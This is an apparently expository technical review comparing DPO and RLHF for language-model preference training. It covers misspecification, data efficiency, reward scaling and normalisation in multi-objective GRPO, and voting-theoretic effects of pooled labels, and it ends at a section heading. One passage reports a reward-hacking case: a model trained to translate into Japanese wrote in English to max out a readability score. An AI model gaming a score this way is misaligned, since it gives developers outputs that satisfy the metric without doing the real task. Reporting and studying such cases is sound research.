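A small example shows why DPO can do worse than RLHF. Two answers are equally good and a third is bad, and the language model is constrained so that the bad answer's log-probability is always midway between the other two. People split evenly between the good answers, which pulls their probabilities together. Comparisons with the bad answer don't break the tie, because raising one good answer lowers the other and the two effects cancel. DPO therefore leaves the model where it started, however bad the third answer is. RLHF uses rewards for individual answers, and the average reward rises if the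 model concentrates on either good answer, because that lowers the bad answer's probability. If the good answers have a reward of 12, the bad one has 0 and $\beta$ is 1, DPO stays at 8 on the RLHF objective, while RLHF reaches about 9.9 by giving one good answer 87% of the probability.

RLHF does worse than DPO if the restriction applies to the reward model instead. A reward model that must score the bad answer midway between the two good ones fits the data best by giving all three the same score, so the second stage gets no signal about which answers are better. DPO with an unrestricted language model finds the best distribution.

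When the reward model and the policy are limited in the same way, RLHF and DPO fit the same function to the same data and produce the same model. Otherwise, either method can do better. In one construction by Shi and colleagues, the reward model can express only one reward function, which wrongly ranks one of two equally good answers above the other. RLHF still beats DPO by 0.73 to 0.67, because the error breaks the tie. In another, a more flexible reward model overstates the rewards twofold and RLHF loses, but by only about five millionths of a unit. These constructions rule out a general ranking of the two methods, but they don't show which does better on typical problems.

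Online DPO collects new comparisons from the model as it trains, but this may not help. In the tie example, it stays stuck even with a sampling scheme designed to make its objective resemble RLHF's.

Shi and colleagues think the language model is more likely to be the limited one because its task is harder. A reward model only has to score finished answers. Under DPO, the language model's probability for each token must also reflect how good the possible continuations are, which depends on the reference model as well as the reward. However, developers often use comparatively small reward models, so the reward model could also be the limited one. OpenAI's InstructGPT, for example, paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter language model.

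The researchers tested the theory on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, treating an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. RLHF beat online DPO when it could use that scorer directly and half of the language model's layers were frozen. DPO won when the language model was fully trainable and the reward model could adjust only its last block and output layer. It also won when both were restricted, which the researchers attribute to an especially weak reward model. The experiments support the theory's predictions about which method wins, but they don't show how large the gaps would be in a modern model.

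### When preference data are scarce

Even adequate models may need different amounts of data. Shi and colleagues consider a reward built from $d$ features of which only $k$ matter, and measure the squared error in estimated reward differences, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. With $n$ comparisons, the errors scale as

$$\text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{explicit reward model: } \frac{k\log d}{n}$$

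If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, $k \log d$ is about 69. Ignoring constants, the explicit reward model needs about a fourteenth as much data.

The proof uses answers of two tokens. The reward for the first token depends on $k$ features, and an explicit reward model has to estimate only those. Under DPO, the probability of the first token must also account for what the reference model is likely to write next. This term can involve all $d$ features, so DPO loses the benefit of the simpler reward. Under the usual linear assumptions, the gap between the two methods would vanish if the model chose whole answers in one step.

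The result is less favourable to practical RLHF than it looks. Reaching $k \log d / n$ requires an estimator that allows at most $k$ active features, and finding the right ones among thousands is generally infeasible. The researchers prove only the square root of that rate for a practical alternative, which penalises the total size of the coefficients. Their proof that DPO can't beat $d/n$ requires a sample of order $d^2$, and at that size the practical estimator's guarantee is no better than DPO's. With 1,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and a million comparisons, the practical estimator's guarantee is about 0.008, compared with 0.001 for DPO. The practical estimator may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

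Real rewards may also be less sparse than in the example. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features were enough. If 5% of 4,096 features matter, even the ideal estimator gives a saving of only about a factor of 2.4.

Their experiment is better evidence for practice because it used ordinary training. They trained a reward model and a DPO model on the same 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, labelled for either overall quality or safety. As the data shrank, the explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label. A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), likewise concludes that the better method depends on how expressive the models are, the amount of data and which assumptions fail.

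### DPO as a weighted projection

Gopalan and colleagues describe exactly what DPO finds when the language model is limited. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of implicit rewards that the model can express, and $n_{ab}$ the number of times annotators compare answers $a$ and $b$. With unlimited clean data, DPO finds

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{a,b} n_{ab}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{*}_{ab} \,\|\, p^{r}_{ab}\big)$$

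where $p^{*}_{ab}$ is the true share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$, and $p^{r}_{ab}$ is the share that reward $r$ predicts. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. If it doesn't, some pairs must fit badly, and DPO sacrifices accuracy on rare pairs to fit common ones. Fitting a straight line to a curve has the same problem, since the slope depends on where the measurements were taken.

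The reward that best fits the preferences doesn't necessarily lead to the best available model. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that training selects for how well the preferences are fit, not for how close the model is to the ideal one. Linking the two requires further assumptions, and there is no full theory yet.

The example from Gopalan and colleagues in which DPO could lower the average reward can be solved by hand. It has three answers, best, middle and worst, with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The model has one parameter, $\theta$, which starts at 0, and the answers' probabilities are proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1, respectively.

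With $\beta$ at 1, the implicit reward of the middle answer exceeds that of the worst by $\theta$. The true difference is 1, so this pair calls for $\theta = 1$. The best answer's implicit reward exceeds the worst's by $-\theta$, and the true difference is 2, so that pair calls for $\theta = -2$. Best against middle calls for $\theta = -0.5$. No single value satisfies all three, and DPO settles on a compromise that depends on the counts:

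| Comparisons in the data | $\theta$ | Probability of best answer | Average reward | Average reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all middle against worst | +1.00 | 9% | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.43 | 48% | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| Nearly all best against middle | −0.50 | 51% | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| Nearly all best against worst | −2.00 | 87% | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 67% | 2.42 | 2.15 |

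In the top row, DPO has correctly learned that 73% of people prefer the middle answer to the worst, yet the model now favours the middle answer over the best one. The starting model gives each answer a one-in-three chance, so missing coverage isn't the cause.

The reversal requires lopsided data. It happens only if the number of comparisons of middle against worst exceeds the sum of twice the number of best against middle and 1.65 times the number of best against worst. If the other two pairs are equally common, middle against worst must make up more than about 65% of all comparisons. When all three pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the right direction. In a real dataset, though, nobody knows which pairs the model can't fit together. Gopalan (2025) warns in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* that this makes such failures hard to anticipate.

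### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of every answer in the training data. The offsets absorb the parts of the true reward that the language model can't express, so those parts no longer distort the model's parameters. Without a constraint, the offsets could fit all the preferences by themselves, and the model would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only combinations of offsets that wouldn't change a small RLHF update when added to the reward.

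In the three-answer example, this means that the best and middle answers must share the same offset. If it is $c$ relative to the worst answer's, the three conditions become

$$\theta + c = 1, \qquad -\theta + c = 2, \qquad 2\theta = -1$$

and $\theta = -0.5$ with $c = 1.5$ satisfies all of them. The solution is the same for any mix of comparisons that connects the three answers, so the counts no longer matter. However, RLHF's optimum is $\theta = -1$, so AuxDPO goes only half as far. The proof that the two agree requires a $\beta$ large enough to keep the model close to its starting point, and developers commonly use small values such as 0.1.

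The practical version is also looser than the theory. In theory, there are far more possible answers than parameters, so many combinations of offsets satisfy the constraint. But a batch of training data contains far fewer answers than a large model has parameters, so usually only offsets of zero would satisfy it exactly. For large models, the researchers penalize violations of the constraint instead of enforcing it exactly, and they keep the offsets away from zero.

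AuxDPO still did well in their experiments, which used three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on questions from the benchmark itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. AuxDPO beat DPO in every reported comparison on the three models, although IPO beat AuxDPO in one.

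The researchers also varied how much of the model they trained. They report that AuxDPO's advantage was clear when they trained only the last block or a small adapter, as one would expect if limited capacity causes the problem. But they didn't include two-stage RLHF in these comparisons, so we can't tell whether AuxDPO recovers what DPO loses relative to it.

### Does equivalence depend on the reference model?

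*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* locates the problem elsewhere. It argues that the two methods are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Write $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model's log-odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one, and $\Delta r$ for the true reward difference. The condition is

$$\delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta} > 0$$

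The condition can fail if the reference model strongly favours the worse answer. In the first worked example of DPO, $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is −6. If 62% of people prefer the better answer, $\Delta r$ is 0.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, RLHF raises the better answer's log-odds by 5, to −1, so the worse answer remains more likely.

DPO nevertheless reaches the same result, so the methods can agree even when the condition fails. When labels follow Bradley-Terry proportions, DPO's optimal margin is the log-odds of the vote, here 0.5. This margin also corresponds to an increase of 5 in the model's log-odds, wherever the reference model starts. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the same optimum.

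They can also disagree when it holds, because fixed labels push DPO's margin towards infinity whichever answer the reference model favours.

The proof in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* is flawed because it changes its assumptions about labels partway through. To show that the methods agree when the paper's condition holds, it uses preference probabilities. To show that they disagree when the condition fails, it widens the margin on one pair and counts only labels for the winner, which lowers the loss whether or not the condition holds. The paper states in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO is valid in either case, and a later formula gives DPO the same optimum as RLHF, so the claimed "if and only if" is mistaken.

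The paper documents a real limitation, but RLHF shares it. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs. The reward shifted the log-odds by only 0.2 on average, while the reference model's log-odds had a standard deviation of about 47. The log-odds are computed from the probabilities of whole answers, which depend heavily on length, so the failure rate doesn't mean the model misjudged quality in 45.5% of cases.

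The proposed fix, constrained preference optimization, requires a wider margin than DPO does. It raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, from DPO's 28.9% to 32.6%. The advantage grew when the researchers damaged the reference model by training it on rejected answers. On AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark, the new method had a length-adjusted win rate of 27.6%, compared with 17.2% for DPO. Pushing harder than is optimal under the RLHF objective can evidently help when the starting model is poor, but this doesn't affect whether DPO and RLHF share an optimum.

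### Comparison counts as a second set of weights

None of these theorems covers multiple objectives, so we can only infer their consequences for trade-offs. The projection result suggests that, when the language model is limited, how often each comparison appears in the data acts as a second, unstated set of weights.

Suppose that the rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in the example are weighted totals, and that the developer gives helpfulness and harmlessness a weight of one half each. The best answer scores 2 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, the middle answer scores 4 and 0, and the worst scores 1 on both. Annotators judge by the weighted total, and their choices vary only as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

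With the stated weights fixed at 0.5 and 0.5, the trade-off DPO produces ranges from mostly helpful to mostly harmless, depending on how often each pair of responses is compared. If nearly all comparisons are of middle against worst, the model averages 3.1 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness. With equal counts, the averages are 2.1 and 2.2. If nearly all comparisons are of best against worst, they are 1.9 and 3.6.

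With loss weighting, each objective's contribution to the loss on a given pair is multiplied by its weight and by the share of its comparisons that involve that pair, so doubling the share has the same effect on that term as doubling the weight. Averaging each objective's loss over its own dataset corrects for differences in dataset size, but not for how the comparisons are distributed within each dataset.

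An adequate explicit reward model would remove this dependence if it had enough data on every relevant pair. It would recover the same reward from any mix of comparisons, and the second stage would then find the best trade-off that the language model allows. A limited reward model does not remove the dependence, because fitting it is also a weighted projection. Combining several reward models also introduces problems of scale.

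It is unknown how much this matters in a large language model. A model with billions of parameters is far more flexible than one with a single parameter, though training with a small adapter restricts it considerably. Developers could measure the effect by changing how often each pair appears in training while keeping the labels and objective weights fixed. If the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness changed, it would depend on how often pairs appear as well as on the stated weights.

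## Evidence that explicit reward models change the stated weights

A reward model's scores can act as hidden weights, as can the composition of a dataset. Chen and colleagues assert that explicit reward models distort the user's preferences, but the main text of their paper doesn't derive this. They object specifically that MODPO needs separate reward models for different weights and that conflicting gradients still cause trouble. Neither problem would change what a stated weight means. Distortion could still come from the scale of the scores, the way reinforcement learning normalises them, or errors in them that training exploits.

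### Reward scale and label noise

A reward model's estimate of the size of a difference depends only on how often annotators disagree, so label noise affects the scale of its scores. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) fit rewards to individual users in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, and warn that the learned scale can therefore vary widely between users. The scale can vary between objectives for the same reason.

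Suppose that two answers one standard deviation apart in helpfulness split annotators 73 to 27, while two answers one standard deviation apart in harmlessness split them 98 to 2. Under Bradley-Terry, the helpfulness scores $r_1$ then have a standard deviation, or spread, of 1, and the harmlessness scores $r_2$ have a spread of 4. A developer who considers the objectives equally important sets both weights to 0.5. With $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the same scores measured in units of their own spread, the weighted reward is

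$$0.5\,r_1 + 0.5\,r_2 = 0.5\,z_1 + 2\,z_2 = 2.5\,(0.2\,z_1 + 0.8\,z_2)$$

The equal weights act as weights of 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness. To give a typical difference in each objective the same influence, the developer would have to enter 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness.

This is a distortion only if the spreads differ for reasons that the developer doesn't care about. A developer who wants an exchange rate in Bradley-Terry units gets one. But those units also depend on how carefully people label. If annotators marked the wrong answer in a fifth of the harmlessness comparisons, the 98% majority would shrink to 79% and the reward difference would shrink from 4 to 1.3, so harmlessness would lose two-thirds of its influence even though nobody's values had changed.

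Training settings also affect the scale of the rewards. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes how ordinary reward models can push predicted preference probabilities towards 1. The paper's own reward model reads $N$ example preferences before it scores an answer, and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ keeps its predictions away from certainty. With the uniform prior used in the paper, its theorem implies that the optimal reward difference for a labelled pair is $\log(1 + N/\lambda)$. Across the experimental settings, this difference ranges from 0.69 to 5.08 for the same label. The penalty stops the rewards from growing without limit, but their final size depends on a training choice, not on how important the objective is.

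### Summing the rewards before normalising

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and scores them. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the answer's probability. With several objectives, developers commonly add the weighted rewards and normalise the total in the same way.

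Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compare this with normalising each reward first and then adding. In terms of the separately normalised rewards, summing first replaces each weight $w_k$ with

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_S}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of reward $k$ within the group and $\sigma_S$ is the spread of the weighted sum. With spreads of 1 and 4, equal weights again stand in a ratio of 1 to 4.

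Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had already derived the correlation between the advantage and each reward. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, like those in their simulated example, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalising each reward separately makes both correlations 0.71. In another simulation, GRPO chose among 50 options using three rewards that all depended on the same hidden value of the option but had very different amounts of random noise. The noisiest reward dominated, and GRPO learned the other two slowly or not at all.

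The driving experiments of Girgis and colleagues come closer to a test of whether a model follows its weights. They trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan a car's path, with separate rewards for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction, and a bundle of goals such as progress and comfort. Raising the drivable-area weight from 0.25 to 0.8, and lowering the others, improved compliance as follows:

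| Order of operations | Compliance at weight 0.25 | Compliance at weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, then normalise | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| Normalise, then sum | 66.1% | 76.5% |

The model responded much more to the weight when each reward was normalised separately. Even so, it complied less often than before reinforcement learning, when its compliance rate was 78.9%.

The same researchers also tested a method that sets the weights automatically, raising a rule's weight whenever the model breaks that rule too often. Normalising first raised a 7-billion-parameter model's correctness on school maths problems from 73.1% to 88.7%. A version based on PPO, which uses a learned value model in place of group statistics, reached 89.1%. This suggests that the group normalisation caused the problem, not the use of explicit rewards, although the PPO version did worse than both GRPO versions on smaller models.

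Dropping the division by the standard deviation isn't a reliable fix. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Ordinary GRPO produced the right format 76.3% of the time. Normalising the rewards separately raised this to 80.7% and improved accuracy, while GRPO without the division produced the right format 0% of the time. Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to unstable training, but it is also consistent with a mismatch of scale, since the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward.

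### Normalising each reward separately

Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) recommend the opposite in a control paper on hybrid trucks, *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*. They prove that summing the rewards before normalising preserves the stated weights, whereas normalising each reward first replaces them with weights proportional to $w_k/\sigma_k$. Both proofs are correct, but the recommendations differ because Girgis and colleagues express the weights in units of each reward's spread, while Rownak and colleagues use the rewards' original units.

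In the example with spreads of 1 and 4, separate normalisation turns equal weights into 0.8 and 0.2 on the original scores, the reverse of the earlier result. This corrects the trade-off if the spreads are accidents of labelling, but distorts it by the same amount if they reflect real differences in what is at stake. Rownak and colleagues had already used fixed constants to put six objectives, including fuel use and battery ageing, on a common scale. When they moved the normalisation before the weighting in one retraining run, the controller's behaviour varied little with the stated preference.

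Separate normalisation also changes the exchange rate between objectives during training. Suppose the model learns to avoid nearly all harm, and the spread of harmlessness scores within a group falls from 4 to 0.1 while that of helpfulness stays at 1. The effective weight on the original harmlessness score rises from 0.2 to 0.91, so even trivial differences in harmlessness strongly affect training. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses a small constant in the denominator to stabilise rewards that barely vary, but the constant is too small to prevent a shift like this.

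Summing the rewards first keeps the ratio of the weights within a group, but it divides each group by a different number. If the answers to one prompt differ by 0.1 in helpfulness and the answers to another differ by 10 in harmlessness, both prompts produce advantages of about the same size. The problem gets worse when rewards move in opposite directions, which, as *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* notes, can shrink the shared denominator and amplify noise. For two equally weighted rewards with equal spreads, a correlation of −0.9 makes the denominator about a third of what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

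Another common objection to summing first is that answers with equal weighted totals receive equal advantages. This is less convincing, because a developer who states linear weights has declared those answers equally good. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that the advantages are equal and concludes that GRPO discards information about the trade-off. *LightningRL* (2026) likewise counts it as an improvement that separate normalisation leaves fewer answers with nearly identical advantages. Treating answers with equal totals differently may help the model learn, but it doesn't follow the weights more faithfully.

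A model can respond weakly to the weights even when nothing has distorted them. Liu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct maths answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5. On AIME, a difficult maths competition, the share of overlong answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points with either order of normalisation. It rose clearly only when the length weight was 0.25. Liu and colleagues explain that the length reward is much easier to earn, so the model optimises for it whatever its weight.

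This behaviour may follow from maximising the weighted sum. With both weights at 1, ordinary GRPO cut the share of overlong answers from 85.6% to 2.1%, while accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2%. On those figures, the trained model has a higher weighted total than the original until the length weight drops below about 0.06. Intermediate models might score higher still at low length weights, but a developer who wanted to protect accuracy had chosen weights that didn't reflect that aim. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers, the share of overlong answers rose steadily as the length weight fell.

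### Errors that training exploits

Even when scores are summed with the stated weights, the real trade-off moves away from the stated one if one of the scores stops measuring its objective. Optimisation raises the total by any available means, so it concentrates on the score that is easiest to raise without improving the objective.

Ichihara and colleagues observed this when they trained small models to translate, using scores for accuracy and readability that were weighted equally. A Llama model translating into Japanese learned to get an almost perfect readability score by writing in English. Its average readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. GPT-4o-mini, which judged overall quality, rated the trained model's output better than the original model's only 35.6% of the time. When the two scores were normalised separately, readability barely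 rose, accuracy reached 0.66, and the judge rated the trained model's output better 68.8% of the time.

Their follow-up on Chinese shows how much of the problem lay in the score. The table gives the share of outputs that weren't in Chinese, with the original readability score and with a version that heavily penalises other languages:

| Model | Original score | Score with language penalty |
|---|---|---|
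| Before training | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Sum, then normalise | 68.7% | 1.2% |
| Normalise, then sum | 5.6% | 0.6% |

Repairing the score nearly eliminated the failure under either order. It also brought the quality judgements close together (71.5% for ordinary GRPO and 74.0% for separate normalisation). Changing the order had limited the damage from a bad scorer by reducing its influence, but it would also have reduced the influence of a good scorer with a large spread.

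These errors are a drawback of explicit rewards, but they aren't errors in the weights. A developer can read the English "translations", see which score they satisfy, and correct that score.

### What the remedies do to a weight

Each remedy for mismatched scales also redefines the weight. Take the earlier pair of answers, in which A is more helpful than B by 1 and less harmless by 5. The last column, calculated for this example, gives the helpfulness weight above which A wins:

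| Treatment of the scores | Helpfulness, A minus B | Harmlessness, A minus B | A wins above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | −5 | 0.83 |
| Subtract a constant for each prompt | +1 | −5 | 0.83 |
| Z-scores with fixed spreads of 1 and 4 | +1 | −1.25 | 0.56 |
| Chance of beating the other answer | +0.46 | −0.99 | 0.68 |
| Z-scores across these two answers | +2 | −2 | 0.50 |
| Min-max scaling across these two answers | +1 | −1 | 0.50 |

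A z-score is a score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. In a group of two responses, z-scores keep only the order of the scores, so the response favored by the objectives with more total weight gets the higher combined score. This threshold is the same as in loss weighting with one label per objective. In larger groups, z-scores keep some information about the relative size of the differences.

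Fixed z-scores keep the relative weights of the rewards from shifting between groups. Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's average and spread once, on translation data from 2021, and used those values throughout. The models no longer exploited the readability score, and results were only slightly worse than with group-by-group normalisation. The researchers infer that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group. However, the statistics differ between kinds of text, which they found could make learning unstable.

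Equalising the scales doesn't guarantee progress on both objectives. In another experiment, Ichihara and colleagues combined a learned preference reward, which tends to favour long answers, with a reward for matching a reference length. Ordinary GRPO raised a Qwen model's preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With separate normalisation, the scores were 5.51 and 0.44, close to their starting values. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for two conflicting objectives of equal importance, though a developer might conclude that the training had achieved very little. They left unequal weights to future work.

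Min-max scaling maps the lowest possible score to 0 and the highest to 1, so it needs known limits. *Which Preferences to Train On?* lists two earlier multi-objective methods that require reward ranges or bounds in advance. The choice of limits also affects how much each objective counts. If harmlessness scores normally span 10 points and one outlier stretches the range to 40, harmlessness counts for a quarter as much for every other answer. None of these papers tests min-max scaling on its own.

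Poddar and colleagues replace the raw reward with a bounded score from a pairwise classifier, which depends on how an answer compares with alternatives. They report that this improves the trained policies. Such a score is close to a rank, and it protects against a reward model with an inflated scale. It also caps the influence of extreme harm, which is why A wins in the table at a weight where B would still win on the unscaled rewards.

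Normalisation against the reference model does less than its name suggests. Wang and colleagues transform each reward by

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp(r(x,y')/\beta)\big]$$

and describe the result as a shared scale. The subtracted term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so spreads of 1 and 4 remain 1 and 4. The transformation matters for rules that maximise the worst objective, because those compare the levels of different rewards, but it leaves a weighted sum's choice between answers unchanged. The transformed reward is also exactly the implicit reward of the best model for $r$. Implicit rewards therefore share a zero point but have the same arbitrary spreads as explicit ones.

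### Direct methods under the same test

Loss weighting is less exposed to this mismatch, which is the best argument for Chen and colleagues' claim. In the earlier example, the objectives are equally important, and their typical differences are 1 and 4 only because annotators label harmlessness more consistently. If the objectives conflict on a pair with those differences, an even-handed method should set the margin at zero. Reward weighting with equal weights sets it at −1.5, in favour of the more harmless answer. Loss weighting, given enough labels, also favours that answer, but sets the margin at only −0.51 because vote shares can't exceed 100%.

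However, explicit scores are easier to correct. Before any reinforcement learning, a developer can run both reward models on a fixed set of answers, compare the spreads of their scores, and either rescale the scores or keep the difference if it seems justified. Loss weighting allows no such check in advance. The developer could train one DPO model per objective and compare their implicit rewards, but the scale of those rewards would depend on label noise and training length, as it does for a reward model. Removing the reward model also doesn't guarantee that training will follow the stated weights. Chen and colleagues found that an earlier form of their gradient correction could shift training towards the objective with the smaller weight.

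An explicit reward model can also be built to follow a stated mixture. Hong and colleagues reversed a share of the example preferences given to their reward model and checked whether its judgements on moral dilemmas shifted in proportion. The reward model had a lower calibration error than a language model acting as judge. This test did not cover the behaviour of a language model trained on the reward model's judgements.

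Chen and colleagues tested no method with an explicit reward model, but Wang and colleagues did. They compared a blend of DPO models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour with reinforcement learning on z-scored rewards. The blend's lowest win rate across the three objectives was higher, at 46.3% against 44.6% with a weak KL penalty and 53.1% against 46.1% with a strong one. But both methods aimed to improve the worst-performing objective and took no weights from a user, and they differed in their sources of preference information as well as in their training. None of these studies trains both kinds of method at the same stated weights and measures how far each ends up from the trade-off those weights specify.

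## Theorems on pooling people who disagree

Preference datasets usually mix labels from many people, and the training algorithm has no information about who chose what. If half the annotators want long answers and half want short ones, their pooled labels look like those of one undecided person. Training still produces a single model, so it has to resolve the disagreement by some rule. Theorists have worked out what that rule is, and its results can differ greatly from what people want on average.

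### The Borda count

The rule is close to a voting method named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who put it forward in 18th-century France. For a given prompt, let $\mu$ be the distribution of answers in the dataset. The Borda count of an answer is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to an alternative drawn at random from $\mu$:

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[p(y \succ y')\big]$$

where $p(y \succ y')$ is the share of all annotators who prefer $y$ to $y'$. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to pooled labels ranks answers by this count. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, adapted the result to DPO. The underlying mathematics is much older. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*,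 trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on scoring tournaments.

The proof is short. When DPO adjusts the implicit reward of one answer, the slope of the loss is proportional to the gap between the win rate that the model predicts for that answer and its actual win rate. At the minimum the gap is zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[\sigma\big(s(y) - s(y')\big)\big] = B(y)$$

The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $s(y)$ for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count always has a higher implicit reward. The argument assumes unlimited data and a model that can assign any probability to any answer. It establishes only the order of the implicit rewards, because the final probabilities also depend on the reference model.

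If everyone had the same rewards, the Borda order would match the reward order. When rewards vary between people, the Borda order can differ from the order by average reward, which Shirali and colleagues think a single shared model should maximise. Pooling, like loss weighting, averages vote shares instead of rewards, so an intense preference counts for little more than a firm one.

### Sensitivity to which answers are sampled

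In one of the examples from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups have these rewards for three answers:

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Y has the highest average. Suppose that Z makes up 2% of the sampled answers, and X and Y share the rest equally. The Borda counts are then 0.5014 for Y and 0.5005 for X, so DPO ranks Y first. If Z's share rises to 4%, X moves ahead, with 0.5020 to Y's 0.5018. The order changes even though everyone's preferences are the same and Z is nobody's favourite. X beats Z in 57% of comparisons and Y beats it in only 52%, so more comparisons with Z raise X's count more than Y's.

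The flip is tiny. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, Y goes from about 4% more likely than X to slightly less likely, by under 1%. The gap between DPO and the best model for the average reward is much larger. That model would make Y about 150 times as likely as X, whereas DPO makes them almost equally likely, or makes X about twice as likely as Y if all three answers are equally common in the data.

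More data would not help, because these figures already use the exact vote shares. As with loss weighting, no single set of scores can match all the pooled votes, so the compromise depends on the mix of comparisons. The votes on the other two pairs imply log-odds of 0.07 for X over Z, but the votes on X and Z themselves give 0.30. Gopalan and colleagues found a similar dependence in models with too few parameters, but here it occurs even in a model without that limit.

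The result also depends on how erratically people choose. Shirali and colleagues show that, with equal sampling, halving the effect of every reward difference on people's choices ranks Y above X again, even though the average rewards are unchanged. This happens because smaller differences fall on the straighter part of the sigmoid, where averaging votes is closer to averaging rewards.

### Middling answers

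In another of their examples, three groups of equal size prefer summaries of different lengths. The first gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Short and long summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones average 1. Yet medium summaries have the highest Borda count, at 0.502 against 0.499 for each of the others.

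With $\beta$ at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, DPO would write a medium summary 36% of the time and a short or long one 32% of the time each. The best model for the average reward would write short and long summaries 49% of the time each, and medium ones less than 2% of the time. So DPO favors medium summaries only slightly. Its bigger flaw is that it barely reflects how strong two of the groups' preferences are.

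Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. This shortcut would make the promotion of medium summaries much stronger. Medium summaries win both of their comparisons narrowly, so every label on those pairs would favour them, and DPO would widen their lead without limit.

### Survey evidence

Shirali and colleagues looked for these effects in real opinions from Pew Research Center surveys. One survey asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They divided the respondents into Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, and estimated each group's rewards from how often it chose each option. They then calculated what pooled comparisons between the options would produce. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward, but "Not too likely", which each group ranked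 second or third, had the highest Borda count. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability from some options to others changed the Borda winner.

They chose this question as an illustration. Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, a change in sampling could alter the Borda ranking in only 306 cases (20%) and the top option in 136 (9%). In half of the 306 cases, moving less than 23% of the probability was enough. The Borda and average-reward rankings agreed on most questions, possibly because the political groups often gave similar answers. Respondents picked one option from a list rather than comparing pairs, so the results are evidence about how opinions are spread. No one trained a model on the data.

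### What anonymous labels can't reveal

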